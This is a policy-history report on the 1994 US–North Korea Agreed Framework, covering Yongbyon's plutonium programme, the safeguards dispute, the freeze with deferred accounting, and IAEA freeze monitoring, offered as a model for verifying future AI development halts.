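# Freeze Monitoring and Deferred Accounting in the 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework, and Their Use as a Model for AI Agreements

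## Plutonium, safeguards and the Yongbyon dispute up to 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop running and building its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. For the next eight years, the idle plants were monitored by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before they arrived. The deal postponed that question until work on the new reactors was well advanced, and it collapsed before the work reached that stage.

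Negotiators of an agreement to halt or limit AI development would similarly have to decide whether to count the chips and trained models that companies and governments already own before the halt begins or afterwards. In Korea, the decision to freeze current activity first and account for past production later grew out of a dispute over roughly 90 grams of plutonium. Understanding that dispute requires some reactor physics.

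### How a graphite reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic mass) that splits readily and keeps a chain reaction going. Each split releases heat and two or three neutrons. One of these has to split another uranium-235 nucleus, or the reaction dies out. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb many of the others and then decay within days into plutonium-239, so plutonium inevitably builds up inside the fuel rods.

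A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. Graphite is a good moderator, so a country with uranium ore and pure graphite can make plutonium without learning to enrich uranium. According to *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025), the combination of natural uranium, graphite and carbon dioxide cooling made North Korea's reactor well suited to producing plutonium for weapons.

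The time that fuel spends in the reactor matters too. If it stays long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which bomb designers want to avoid. Engineers measure irradiation as burn-up, the heat that each tonne of fuel has given off, and low burn-up means weapons-grade plutonium. The heat also gives a rough figure for the quantity. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, used this rule for graphite reactors:

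$$\text{plutonium (kg per year)} = P \times C \times 365 \times 0.0009$$

Here *P* is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts and *C* is the capacity factor, the share of its full-power output that the reactor delivers over a year. A 25-megawatt reactor with a capacity factor of 80 percent makes about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, a little more than one weapon's worth. Albright thought North Korea's reactor could probably reach 80 percent at most, and US officials told him that it had run badly at first. Without the operating records, outsiders can estimate only the maximum amount of plutonium.

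The plutonium can't be used in a weapon until someone separates it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Workers behind heavy shielding dissolve the rods in acid, use solvents to separate the plutonium from the uranium and the fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms), and purify it in sealed cabinets called glove boxes. The process leaves highly radioactive liquid waste, which always contains a little plutonium that the solvents missed. That plutonium came from the same rods as the purified product, so analysts can compare the isotopes in the two, which should match.

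Reprocessing also has a civilian rationale. This type of fuel is hard to store because its magnesium-alloy casing breaks down when damp, so reactor operators usually reprocess it.

### The five facilities

Yongbyon lies about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003) divides the nuclear programme of North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), into a Soviet-assisted phase from the end of the 1950s and an indigenous one from 1979, when the country began building its own reactor at Yongbyon. Five facilities from the second phase mattered in the dispute, and the later freeze covered the same five. The reactors are named by their electrical output in megawatts, MW(e), which for these designs is roughly a quarter of their heat output or less.

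| Facility | Place | Purpose | Condition in mid-1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW(e) reactor | Yongbyon | Irradiates about 50 tonnes of uranium fuel | In operation from 1986; shut down in spring 1994 |
| Fuel rod fabrication plant | Yongbyon | Turns uranium concentrate into metal fuel rods | Equipped; metal fuel production dated from 1990 |
| Radiochemical Laboratory | Yongbyon | Reprocesses spent fuel | One line had run; a second was nearly built |
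| 50 MW(e) reactor | Yongbyon | Larger reactor of the same type | Under construction |
| 200 MW(e) reactor | Taechon | Largest reactor of the same type | Under construction |

The two unfinished reactors worried outsiders more than the small one did. Albright estimated that the 50 MW(e) unit alone could make 40 to 53 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. He thought the other, at Taechon, was probably designed to generate electricity, though it could have served as a reserve source of plutonium.

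North Korea also had an older, Soviet-supplied research reactor, which the freeze did not cover. North Korean officials told the IAEA that they had separated a few grams of plutonium from its fuel in 1975.

### What a safeguards agreement requires

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in December 1985. The treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement, under which the state declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the declaration. North Korea's agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined the treaty. Under such an agreement, the state must first file an initial report of the material it holds. Inspectors check the report and then track every later change.

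*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a US General Accounting Office audit for the Senate, describes the IAEA's safeguards tools. In material accounting, inspectors verify the declared quantities of nuclear material and check any changes against the records. Containment and surveillance cover the time between visits. Walls and seals control access to the material, and cameras and other devices detect movement or tampering. On-site inspections let the IAEA look for anything the state has not declared. These tools depend on one another, because someone has to change the cameras' tapes and examine the seals, and a seal is useful only if the inspector who attached it knew what was behind it.

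If the state's explanations still fall short, the agreement allows a special inspection, which can cover places and records that routine inspections do not. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, may report the state to the United Nations if it concludes that the agency cannot rule out diversion to weapons.

Inspectors check an initial report for correctness, meaning that what the state declared is as described, and for completeness, meaning that the state left nothing out. According to public accounts that GAO could not verify, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single reprocessing of damaged fuel rods. That declaration is correct if the 90 grams exist, have the stated composition and came from those rods, and complete only if North Korea had separated no other plutonium. Inspectors can largely establish correctness by weighing and analysing the declared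 material. These measurements cannot establish completeness by themselves, because that depends on what the reactor and the reprocessing plant did in the years before inspections began. Governments have sometimes disputed the IAEA's right to look beyond their declarations, but its practice since the early 1990s has been to check both correctness and completeness.

### The dispute of 1992 and 1993

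North Korea cooperated at first. It filed its initial report on 4 May 1992, and the following week it showed Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, around the unfinished Radiochemical Laboratory. Its officials invited the IAEA to visit any site in the country, whether or not the report listed it. They said the laboratory had separated plutonium only once, in the spring of 1990.

Laboratory analysis soon cast doubt on this. Samples from the glove boxes pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium in the product. Neither result showed how much plutonium was involved. In January 1993, Blix's officials warned Pyongyang that the undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), and the amount remained unknown.

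The amount of any undeclared plutonium depended on its source. According to Albright, IAEA inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the old research reactor than it admitted, which would add a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken fuel out of the 5 MW(e) reactor during a long shutdown in 1989, for which US officials gave lengths ranging from 70 to 100 days. Albright calculated that the operators could have removed at least half the core in that time, and that the fuel would have contained between 7 and 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

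North Korea maintained that almost all the original fuel was still in the reactor. It blamed the mismatched waste on leftovers from the 1975 experiment but produced few operating records to support this. Some US and IAEA officials thought this explanation could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

Hidden waste would have helped to settle the matter, and in autumn 1992 the IAEA began receiving intelligence about two sites near the Radiochemical Laboratory that might contain it. One was a building 50 metres long. Early satellite photographs showed two storeys, but later ones showed earth banked around the lower storey. Trenches had once run from the laboratory to the building. Inspectors who visited it that September had seen only the upper floor. North Korea had buried the other site under soil and landscaping.

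Pyongyang now refused access to both sites, objecting that they were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that calling a site military does not exempt it from inspection, and offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. The complaint about third-party information had some merit, since a state under inspection has reason to fear that its adversary is choosing the targets. But the IAEA's own samples had raised the doubt before the photographs arrived.

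On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites (GAO's report misprints the year as 1983). North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, citing American nuclear threats and the IAEA's partiality. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Board found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted plutonium to weapons, but did not conclude that it had. On 11 June, a day before the notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers it necessary".

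### Partial inspections and the crisis of 1994

After the suspension, the two sides disagreed about North Korea's legal obligations. The IAEA held that North Korea was still a party to the treaty and that the safeguards agreement applied in full. North Korea claimed a unique status under which it owed only "continuity of safeguards", meaning upkeep of the existing seals and cameras. It wanted to settle anything further, including the question of past plutonium, in talks with the United States. According to Blix's report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), when an IAEA team travelled to Pyongyang in September 1993, North Korean officials declined to discuss the discrepancies until the agency admitted its "injustice and partiality".

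Inspectors that summer could work at only two of the seven declared facilities, and by December Blix was telling the Board that safeguards no longer gave "any meaningful assurance" of peaceful use. When inspectors got back into the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, they found that seals were broken and the cameras had not run for parts of the preceding year. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) records that radiation measurements and preliminary sample results showed no sign of recent reprocessing. This gave some reassurance, but the inspectors had to reconstruct by measurement what an unbroken seal would have shown directly.

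In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the 5 MW(e) reactor without the measures the IAEA had requested. Inspectors had wanted to set aside rods from known positions in the core, because later measurements on them could have shown whether this was the original fuel or a replacement. By early June the unloading had gone too far for that. It remained unclear whether North Korea had removed an earlier core in 1989, and Jung and colleagues still treat both possibilities as open.

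The Board responded on 10 June by suspending its non-medical technical aid to North Korea, which Albright puts at about $250,000 a year. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA, effective 13 June, and declared that the inspectors had nothing further to do in the country. The IAEA considered the safeguards agreement still binding because the obligation came from the NPT, not from membership in the agency. Meanwhile, the United States was seeking Security Council sanctions, which China and Japan were reluctant to support. Former President Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions would make war more likely, travelled to Pyongyang and met Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader.

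On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its programme while the two governments negotiated. It would neither refuel the reactor nor reprocess the fuel it had just unloaded, which Albright estimated contained 25 ± 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could stay at Yongbyon to verify the freeze, and the United States suspended its push for sanctions. North Korea still did not agree to let the IAEA determine whether it had diverted plutonium in the past.

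Inspectors could not fully monitor even current activity that summer. In July North Korea kept them out of the fuel fabrication plant and the store for fresh fuel, so they could not tell whether it had made or moved new fuel since March. It let them into both in September, citing progress in its talks with the United States.

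## What the October 1994 agreement froze and what it postponed

The talks that followed Clinton's June announcement ended in Geneva on 21 October 1994. Robert Gallucci signed the Agreed Framework for the United States, and Kang Sok Ju, a first vice-minister of foreign affairs, signed it for North Korea. The text fills four pages of the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), the circular the agency sent to member states at Washington's request. Part I trades the freeze for reactors and fuel oil, and Part IV deals with the NPT and the question of past plutonium. Parts II and III promise better diplomatic relations, American assurances against nuclear attack, and talks between the two Koreas.

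### The freeze and the payment for it

North Korea agreed to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" within one month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze from the start, and give the agency "full cooperation". The agreement does not list the facilities or define a freeze. The IAEA's summary of its mandate lists five plants, and the agency settled the definition in negotiations with North Korea over the following months.

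According to GAO, the freeze barred North Korea from operating the 5 MW(e) reactor, the fuel plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory, and from continuing to build the two larger reactors. Operators could still do maintenance and move equipment or nuclear material if the IAEA observed the work or had made other arrangements for it. Monitoring also covered parts North Korea had already made for the unfinished reactors. These terms left the three finished plants fit to restart. The ban on construction probably mattered more than the ban on operation, because by GAO's figures the two larger reactors together would have made about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year.

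A separate clause covered the plutonium-bearing fuel that North Korea had unloaded that spring. The two governments would find a safe way to store it while the new reactors were built, and then dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. That wording did not rule out reprocessing it abroad, which GAO listed as one of two options. The other was to store the fuel until some country had a deep underground repository ready.

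In return, the United States would organise a consortium to supply light-water reactors (LWRs) with a total capacity of about 2,000 MW(e), by a target date of 2003. LWRs use ordinary water as a moderator, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so their fuel has to be enriched, usually to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. North Korea would have to buy that fuel abroad. LWR fuel stays in the reactor longer, which makes its plutonium harder, though not impossible, to use in bombs. The later supply contract forbade North Korea to reprocess the fuel and let the consortium ask for its removal from the country.

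Until the first LWR was finished, the consortium would also deliver heavy fuel oil for heating and electricity, rising to 500,000 tons a year. In talking points appended to a copy of the *Agreed Framework* (1994), American officials put the first deliveries at 50,000 tons within three months and 150,000 tons in the first year. The oil was meant to replace the energy North Korea gave up by freezing its reactors. North Korea was not yet producing most of that energy, because two of the three reactors did not yet exist and, according to GAO, the reactor sites reportedly had no connection to a power grid.

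The freeze did not cover uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The agreement addressed enrichment only through Part III, where North Korea promised to "consistently take steps" to implement a declaration it had signed with South Korea in December 1991, in which both Koreas renounced reprocessing and enrichment plants. The IAEA was therefore tasked with monitoring five named plants in the plutonium programme, but not with searching for enrichment elsewhere.

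### A political text and a binding contract

GAO concluded in 1996 that the Agreed Framework was a nonbinding political agreement, not a treaty, and the State Department held the same view. State's lawyers pointed to the preamble, in which the two governments "decided" rather than "agreed" to take certain actions. GAO did not find this wording conclusive and put more weight on the absence of any procedure for amendments or disputes, and on a joint statement of June 1995 in which both governments reaffirmed their "political commitments". American officials had wanted a nonbinding agreement because a binding promise of reactors would have limited their freedom to respond to North Korean conduct.

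North Korea did get a personal assurance from Clinton, who wrote to its leader the day before the signing that he would use the "full powers" of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil. If either failed to arrive for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would use those powers to provide it, subject to congressional approval. He made both promises conditional on North Korea keeping to the agreement.

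The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in March 1995. The binding commitments came on 15 December 1995, when KEDO and North Korea signed a supply agreement for two reactors of about 1,000 MW(e) each. KEDO would finance the work, which GAO expected to cost more than $4 billion, and North Korea would repay it without interest over 20 years. A White House fact sheet, published in the US Information Agency's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), describes the delivery schedule as "mutually conditional" and lists steps for North Korea to take, including continuing the freeze and complying fully with safeguards. At a White House briefing that day, published by The American Presidency Project, an official presented the contract as binding North Korea to that compliance. If North Korea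 did not take its steps, KEDO could enforce the agreement by stopping deliveries.

### The order of steps

The table combines the clauses of the Agreed Framework with the conditions in the supply agreement.

| Stage | United States and KEDO | North Korea | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, October 1994 | Set up the consortium; begin oil deliveries within three months | Freezes the five plants within one month; stays in the NPT; stores its spent fuel | Monitor the freeze; maintain "continuity of safeguards" at other facilities |
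| Supply contract, December 1995 | Prepare the site and begin building | Keeps up the freeze | Resume ad hoc and routine inspections, but only at facilities outside the freeze |
| "Significant portion" of the LWR project complete | Have finished the first reactor's buildings | Comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement | Take all steps that the IAEA deems necessary to verify the initial report |
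| Delivery of key nuclear components | Ship the nuclear parts of the first reactor | Starts sending its spent fuel abroad | Apply full safeguards throughout the country |
| Completion | Finish the first reactor, which ends the oil deliveries, and then the second | Has sent away all the spent fuel by the time the first reactor is finished; then starts dismantling, and finishes with the second reactor | Apply full safeguards, including to the new reactors |

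Ad hoc and routine inspections are the ordinary kinds, used to check a state's reports against its records and to verify the location and amount of its nuclear material. In the second stage, inspectors could carry them out at the old research reactor, a store for fuel rods, two small experimental assemblies, and about 30 places around the country that held small quantities of material. GAO describes these sites as generally less significant than the frozen plants. For roughly the first year, inspectors had only "continuity of safeguards" even at these sites. North Korea had used that phrase in 1993 for the limited obligations it believed it still had to the IAEA, and the United States had now accepted it in writing as an interim standard.

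The last stages pair one delivery with one concession. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001), a study from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and Stanford University, sets out a similar sequence in finer steps. In its timeline, the first shipment of nuclear parts coincides with the first shipment of spent fuel out of Yongbyon, and North Korea dismantles its graphite reactors in proportion to deliveries for the second light-water reactor.

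Construction progress triggered each later stage, so only the reactors had a target date, and the accounting had none. The supply agreement left the delivery schedule to a separate protocol planned for 1997, but KEDO's published list of concluded agreements does not include one. The text also reserved no time for the inspectors between the "significant portion" and the first nuclear shipment, although the IAEA later estimated that its checks would take at least three to four years, according to an American envoy quoted by CBS News. The parties never got beyond the second row of the table, and KEDO suspended the project from 1 December 2003.

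### The clause that postponed the accounting

A single sentence, clause 3 of Part IV, sets out the whole postponement. North Korea had to meet all its safeguards obligations once a "significant portion" of the LWR project was complete, and before it received any key nuclear components. Compliance included taking all steps the IAEA might deem necessary, after consultations, to verify the "accuracy and completeness" of North Korea's initial report (inspectors call accuracy "correctness"). The clause favoured the IAEA on substance, since the agency would decide which steps were necessary, but it favoured North Korea on timing.

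Both limits in the clause needed definitions, and the supply agreement provided them. GAO gives their content:

- A *significant portion* would be complete when the first reactor's containment structure, turbine building and other auxiliary buildings were complete, but before the reactor's major systems went in. The containment structure is the heavy shell around a reactor.
- *Key nuclear components* were the items controlled under the Export Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinate their nuclear export rules. They included the nuclear steam supply system, the equipment that produces the steam to drive the turbine.

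The accounting would thus be due when KEDO had constructed the buildings for one power station but had not yet installed a reactor in them. May and colleagues tie the milestone both to work at the Kumho site, on North Korea's east coast, and to the completion in South Korea of the first reactor, so manufacturers in the South could have delayed the accounting as easily as builders in the North.

At the same stage, American law also required the United States and North Korea to conclude an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation before US firms could export major reactor parts. GAO thought this requirement would probably apply, since an American company, Combustion Engineering, supplied the coolant pumps for the chosen design.

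Besides the public text, the two sides drew up a confidential minute, which they have not published, so its contents are known only second-hand. An online encyclopaedia article, *Agreed Framework*, relays reports that under the minute full safeguards would apply once the major non-nuclear components of the first LWR were complete but before key nuclear components were delivered. If those reports are right, the negotiators had already agreed in outline in October 1994 what the supply agreement spelled out 14 months later, and the secrecy concealed little about timing. The reports do not indicate whether the minute dealt with the inspectors' methods.

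The Agreed Framework does not contain the words "special inspection", although the crisis of 1993 had begun with a request for such inspections. American officials said that the clause covered them anyway. According to their talking points, North Korea would accept "special inspections or other steps deemed necessary by the IAEA" before it received any nuclear components, and the Secretaries of State and Defense took the same position. This reading is reasonable, because "all steps" ought to include a kind of inspection that the safeguards agreement already authorises. But it was an American interpretation of general wording, and the IAEA could not have tested it until the third stage.

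### Who authorised the monitoring

The United States and North Korea agreed that the IAEA would monitor the freeze, but the agency did not sign the Agreed Framework, and the two countries had no power to instruct it. Its authority to monitor the freeze came from the UN Security Council and its own Board of Governors.

On 4 November 1994 the President of the Security Council issued a statement on the Council's behalf, extracts of which appear in the IAEA's summary of its mandate. The Council asked the IAEA to take all steps it considered necessary to monitor the freeze, and separately asked it to verify North Korea's full compliance with the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board approved the monitoring on 11 November, ten days before the freeze was due to be complete.

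The Council also declared that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force". It described the freeze as a voluntary measure beyond what the NPT and the safeguards agreement required, and noted that monitoring such a measure was within the scope of verification under the safeguards agreement.

The duty to keep the five plants idle came from the Agreed Framework alone, while the IAEA claimed its right to inspect them under North Korea's older, binding safeguards agreement. No safeguards agreement could have obliged North Korea to shut a plant, because the NPT lets a state without nuclear weapons build reactors, and even separate and stockpile plutonium, as long as inspectors can account for the material.

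### The dispute over the legal basis

According to the IAEA's account in GAO's report, North Korea considered the safeguards agreement invalid for the frozen plants and accepted monitoring there only because of the Agreed Framework. The IAEA held that the safeguards agreement applied everywhere and that all its work in the country, including freeze monitoring, was based on it.

Each side could find support in the text. In clause 1 of Part IV, North Korea promised to remain in the NPT and to "allow implementation" of its safeguards agreement, with no exception for the frozen plants. But clause 2 resumed ordinary inspections only at facilities outside the freeze, and clause 3 postponed full compliance. The most natural way to reconcile these clauses is to read them as keeping the safeguards agreement in force while giving North Korea more time to carry out part of it. Even on that reading,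 the IAEA could have a right to a measurement but no practical way to insist on it before the third stage.

The two positions led to different answers when an inspector asked for something at Yongbyon.

| Inspector's request | Rights from the safeguards agreement | Rights from the Agreed Framework alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a frozen plant is idle | Yes | Yes |
| Require that the plant stay idle | No; a state may run it under inspection | Yes |
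| Measure the plutonium in the spent fuel | Yes | Not until the "significant portion" is complete |
| Put instruments on the liquid waste tanks | Yes | Not until the "significant portion" is complete |
| Visit the support buildings at frozen sites regularly | Yes | Only buildings directly tied to the nuclear programme; others case by case |
| Examine the two suspected waste sites | Yes, by special inspection | Not until the "significant portion" is complete, and then only if "all steps" includes special inspections |

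The waste tanks at the Radiochemical Laboratory were the hardest case because instruments there would have served both the freeze, by showing that nobody was using the plant's pipework, and the accounting, by protecting the waste as evidence of past reprocessing. North Korea treated the request for instruments as part of the accounting, which it said was not yet due, and maintained that it was cooperating fully.

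American officials relied on the phrase "full cooperation". In 1996 the State Department instructed its delegates to the IAEA to remind North Korea that this included, "by definition", preserving information about the history of its nuclear programme. This was a reasonable view of what the deal needed to work, but a weak reading of the text. GAO found that neither the Agreed Framework nor the agreements implementing it defined cooperation during the freeze to include preserving information, and officials from the State Department and the US arms control agency conceded that the duty was only "implicit".

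The law does not explain every refusal. At the facilities outside the freeze, where the text plainly allowed ordinary inspections from December 1995, North Korea let inspectors measure nuclear material and gave them reports on it, but refused to let them wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive particles, a routine measure at similar facilities elsewhere. Such sampling had exposed the discrepancies of 1992. A clearer legal basis would probably not have ended these refusals, but it would have made each one easier to report as a breach.

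The two readings also differed on what would happen if the deal failed. Under the IAEA's reading, its right to inspect would survive because it rested on a safeguards agreement that the NPT required. Under North Korea's reading, the inspectors were in the frozen plants under a nonbinding political agreement, and their right to be there would end with it.

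## How inspectors checked that the plants stayed shut

Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon despite the legal dispute. They had been there continuously since May 1994, when North Korea began unloading the reactor, and from November their main task was to confirm that five named plants stayed idle. They used ordinary safeguards tools, but an official told GAO for its 1997 audit that the IAEA had never before used them for continuous monitoring.

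### The first visit and the resident inspectors

An IAEA technical team visited North Korea from 23 to 28 November 1994, about a month after the signing. It went to the four frozen plants at Yongbyon and to the unfinished 200 MW(e) reactor at Taechon. Blix told the Board on 8 December that the three finished plants were not running and that construction of the two large reactors had stopped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Program Frozen, Agency Says*, he also confirmed that North Korea was cooperating fully, though a "few remaining areas" needed further discussion.

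Some of those areas were still in dispute years later. The two sides held 17 rounds of technical talks up to November 2001, and the IAEA reported no progress on the key issues. North Korea also tied these talks to its dealings with the United States, and called off a round in May 1995 because negotiations over the new reactors had stalled. The resident inspectors kept working through the stalemate, so the monitoring did not depend on the talks going well.

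The team had returned in January 1995 to settle the monitoring routine. North Korea accepted seals, cameras and a permanent inspector presence. It also accepted ten more inspectors, which mattered because a state may reject individual inspectors the IAEA proposes. Three or four inspectors usually lived near Yongbyon while work on the spent fuel continued, rotating every few weeks. When that work ended, the IAEA planned to keep two there, the fewest it thought credible. The agency's work in North Korea cost about $5 million in 1995 and $6.7 million in 1996, according to GAO. The fuel oil North Korea received for 1996 cost about ten times as much as the agency's work that year.

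### Seals, cameras and photographs

Inspectors relied mainly on tamper-indicating seals, which are closures fixed to a valve, door or container that show damage if anyone opens them. Seals make a secret restart much harder, though they cannot stop an operator from restarting a plant. Inspectors sealed equipment throughout the three finished plants and checked the seals frequently. Video cameras recorded movement between checks, and North Korea later let the IAEA replace the analogue cameras with digital ones.

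North Korea did not allow seals in some areas, mostly in the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors visited these areas at short notice instead, giving between 20 minutes and an hour's warning, which was possible only because they lived nearby. An hour is long enough to switch off a motor, but probably not to remove the traces of a reprocessing run. The IAEA regarded the visits as an interim measure until the two sides agreed on seals or instruments there.

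At the two unfinished reactors, the team photographed the construction as a baseline. Inspectors returned a few times a year to take new photographs and compare them with the old ones. Infrequent visits were enough because building a reactor is slow and hard to hide. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal 2003), a paper on how to restore the freeze after it collapsed, describes both reactors as years from completion in 1994. A few months of undetected work would have brought North Korea little closer to using them.

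### Why the inspectors did not need to know the past

All of these methods detect change from a known state. The plutonium that North Korea had separated by any later date can be written as a sum:

$$P_{\text{later}} = P_{\text{1994}} + P_{\text{new}}$$

Here *P*₁₉₉₄ is the amount of plutonium North Korea had separated before the freeze, and *P*ₙₑᵥᵥ is whatever it separated afterwards. The dispute of 1992 and 1993 was about *P*₁₉₉₄, but monitoring the freeze concerned only *P*ₙₑᵥᵥ, so inspectors could show that the five plants were adding nothing without knowing *P*₁₉₉₄. If an inspector sealed a valve in 1994 and found the seal intact in 1998, nobody had opened that valve in between, whether North Korea had earlier separated 90 grams of plutonium or several kilograms.

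The method requires that inspectors know the starting state and that the seals and cameras cover every practical way of changing it. Most of the gaps in the monitoring came from failing to meet one of these requirements. For example, the IAEA never got a full count of the parts made for the unfinished reactors, so it had no baseline for detecting changes.

### Maintenance under observation

The freeze allowed North Korea to do maintenance at the plants if it gave notice and inspectors observed the work, so some activity continued. Inspectors watched North Korea service the 5 MW(e) reactor in 1995. The harder cases came in 1998, when North Korea was openly dissatisfied with progress on the Agreed Framework.

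In April of that year North Korea asked to build an oil-fired boiler at the site of the frozen reactor, using turbines and generators already there, to produce electricity and heat for the district. The IAEA did not object, on the understanding that inspectors could visit the boiler building and its support buildings. In May North Korea asked to remove some seals at the Radiochemical Laboratory for inspection and maintenance. The agency required that inspectors watch the work and that the operators neither clean the equipment nor run any solutions through it, since either could destroy evidence of past reprocessing.

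In June, North Korean officials said they planned to move 8,000 fresh fuel rods, a full load for the 5 MW(e) reactor, into the storage area inside the reactor building, and described this as maintenance of the rods. The IAEA replied that the transfer was incompatible with the freeze and that no maintenance need justified it. Even if inspectors had observed every step, the transfer would have brought North Korea closer to restarting the reactor. Checking the freeze therefore required someone to judge whether the work served only to maintain the plant, as well as to observe what the operators did.

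### Canning the spent fuel

The most dangerous material at Yongbyon was the fuel that North Korea had unloaded in 1994. Moon (2003), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, puts the number of rods at 8,017. The rods lay in a pond beside the reactor, and their magnesium-alloy casing was corroding. North Korea's water treatment system had failed on its first day of operation. When American officials discussed the problem with North Korea in late 1994 and early 1995, the rods had been in untreated water for more than six months, and about an inch of sludge covered the bottom of the pond.

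The US Department of Energy, which took on the job of stabilising the fuel, expected to clean the pond in about a month for $2.1 million. Funding approvals and permission to enter the country took so long that the sludge was up to six inches deep by the time its team arrived in September 1995. The cleaning took five months and cost $2.44 million. Almost nothing the team needed was available in North Korea, so by April 1997 the department had shipped in more than 200 tons of equipment and supplies.

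Canning began at the end of April 1996. Workers put about 20 rods into each stainless steel can, bolted the lid shut, and replaced the water inside with argon and a little oxygen to slow further corrosion. They then put the cans, about 400 of them, into underwater racks. In 1995 the IAEA had asked for changes to the racks' design so that inspectors could seal the cans in place. Each can had a serial number, and both the IAEA and the Department of Energy recorded how many rods it held.

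North Korea allowed inspectors to make two checks on the rods during canning. They took a basic gamma-radiation reading, which showed that a rod had been in a reactor, and weighed the rod to confirm that it was made of uranium metal. Without these checks, North Korea could have canned dummies or unused fuel and kept the real rods for reprocessing. North Korea refused to let inspectors measure the plutonium in the rods.

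Canning let inspectors guard 400 sealed containers instead of 8,000 decaying rods, and it removed the safety reason for reprocessing the fuel. The cans would also slow anyone who wanted the plutonium. Wolfsthal estimated that workers at Yongbyon could safely empty at most 8 to 10 cans a day, so emptying all of them would take 40 to 50 days. He put the likely range at one to six months, because the workers could go faster by cutting corners, but some of the equipment was in poor condition and could slow them down.

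Inspectors relied almost entirely on the seals to know that the rods had not been swapped. North Korea had not allowed detailed radiation measurements of individual rods, so the inspectors had no "fingerprint" of each one. Wolfsthal pointed out that if the seals were ever broken, inspectors returning to the pond could not prove rod by rod that the fuel was the same. They would have to use clues such as the cans' weight, the state of the bolts and the silt on the lids.

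North Korea also used unfinished canning as leverage. In late April 1998, with 97 percent of the rods in sealed cans, it had the work suspended and tied its completion to progress on the Agreed Framework. In June it told the IAEA that the remaining rods were corroding and that it would have to either can them or reprocess them. It linked the maintenance then under way at the Radiochemical Laboratory to reprocessing. If the plutonium was spread evenly, the remaining 3 percent of the rods held less than a kilogram of it, well short of the amount needed for a weapon. But restarting the laboratory for even a small batch would have ended the freeze. According to the IAEA, the teams finished canning all the rods they could retrieve at the end of April 2000, while Moon dates the end of the American work to January 2001.

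### The missing account of graphite blocks

Monitoring was supposed to cover the parts that North Korea had already made for its two unfinished reactors, especially the graphite blocks that would surround the fuel. The IAEA asked repeatedly how many blocks there were and where North Korea kept them. If North Korea had a hidden stock, it could finish a reactor sooner after leaving the agreement, and photographs of the building sites would give no warning.

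North Korea was slow to answer inspectors about its reactor graphite. In January 1997 it accepted that the graphite for the 50 MW(e) reactor was subject to monitoring and showed inspectors about half the blocks the reactor needed. It said that it had made none for the 200 MW(e) reactor, and that it had stopped making blocks and other nuclear parts in July 1993 because it was discussing light-water reactors with the United States. A year later it showed inspectors more blocks, so the first set had probably been incomplete. By August 1998 it still had not formally confirmed that production had stopped.

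How suspicious the half-finished set of graphite blocks looks depends on how close the reactors were to completion. In January 1995 the US Secretary of Defense told Congress that North Korea had expected to complete the smaller reactor in 1995 and the larger one in 1996. On that schedule, all the graphite for the 50 MW(e) reactor should have existed, and GAO pointed out the mismatch. If Wolfsthal is right that both reactors were years from completion, the half-finished set is less surprising. The IAEA said only that North Korea's explanation was not enough to rule out that more parts existed, and did not accuse it of hiding any.

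Inspectors also could not be sure that the graphite blocks they had seen were nuclear grade, meaning pure enough for a reactor, because North Korea refused the IAEA's request to take samples. If the blocks were ordinary graphite, the reactor-grade ones might have been somewhere else.

### The mixer-settlers and the new process line

The Radiochemical Laboratory separated plutonium in machines called mixer-settlers, which stir the dissolved fuel with a solvent and then let the two liquids separate. North Korea told the IAEA it had to run them regularly to keep them working, in case the Agreed Framework collapsed and it decided to resume its programme. The IAEA therefore allowed it to run them briefly each month while inspectors watched.

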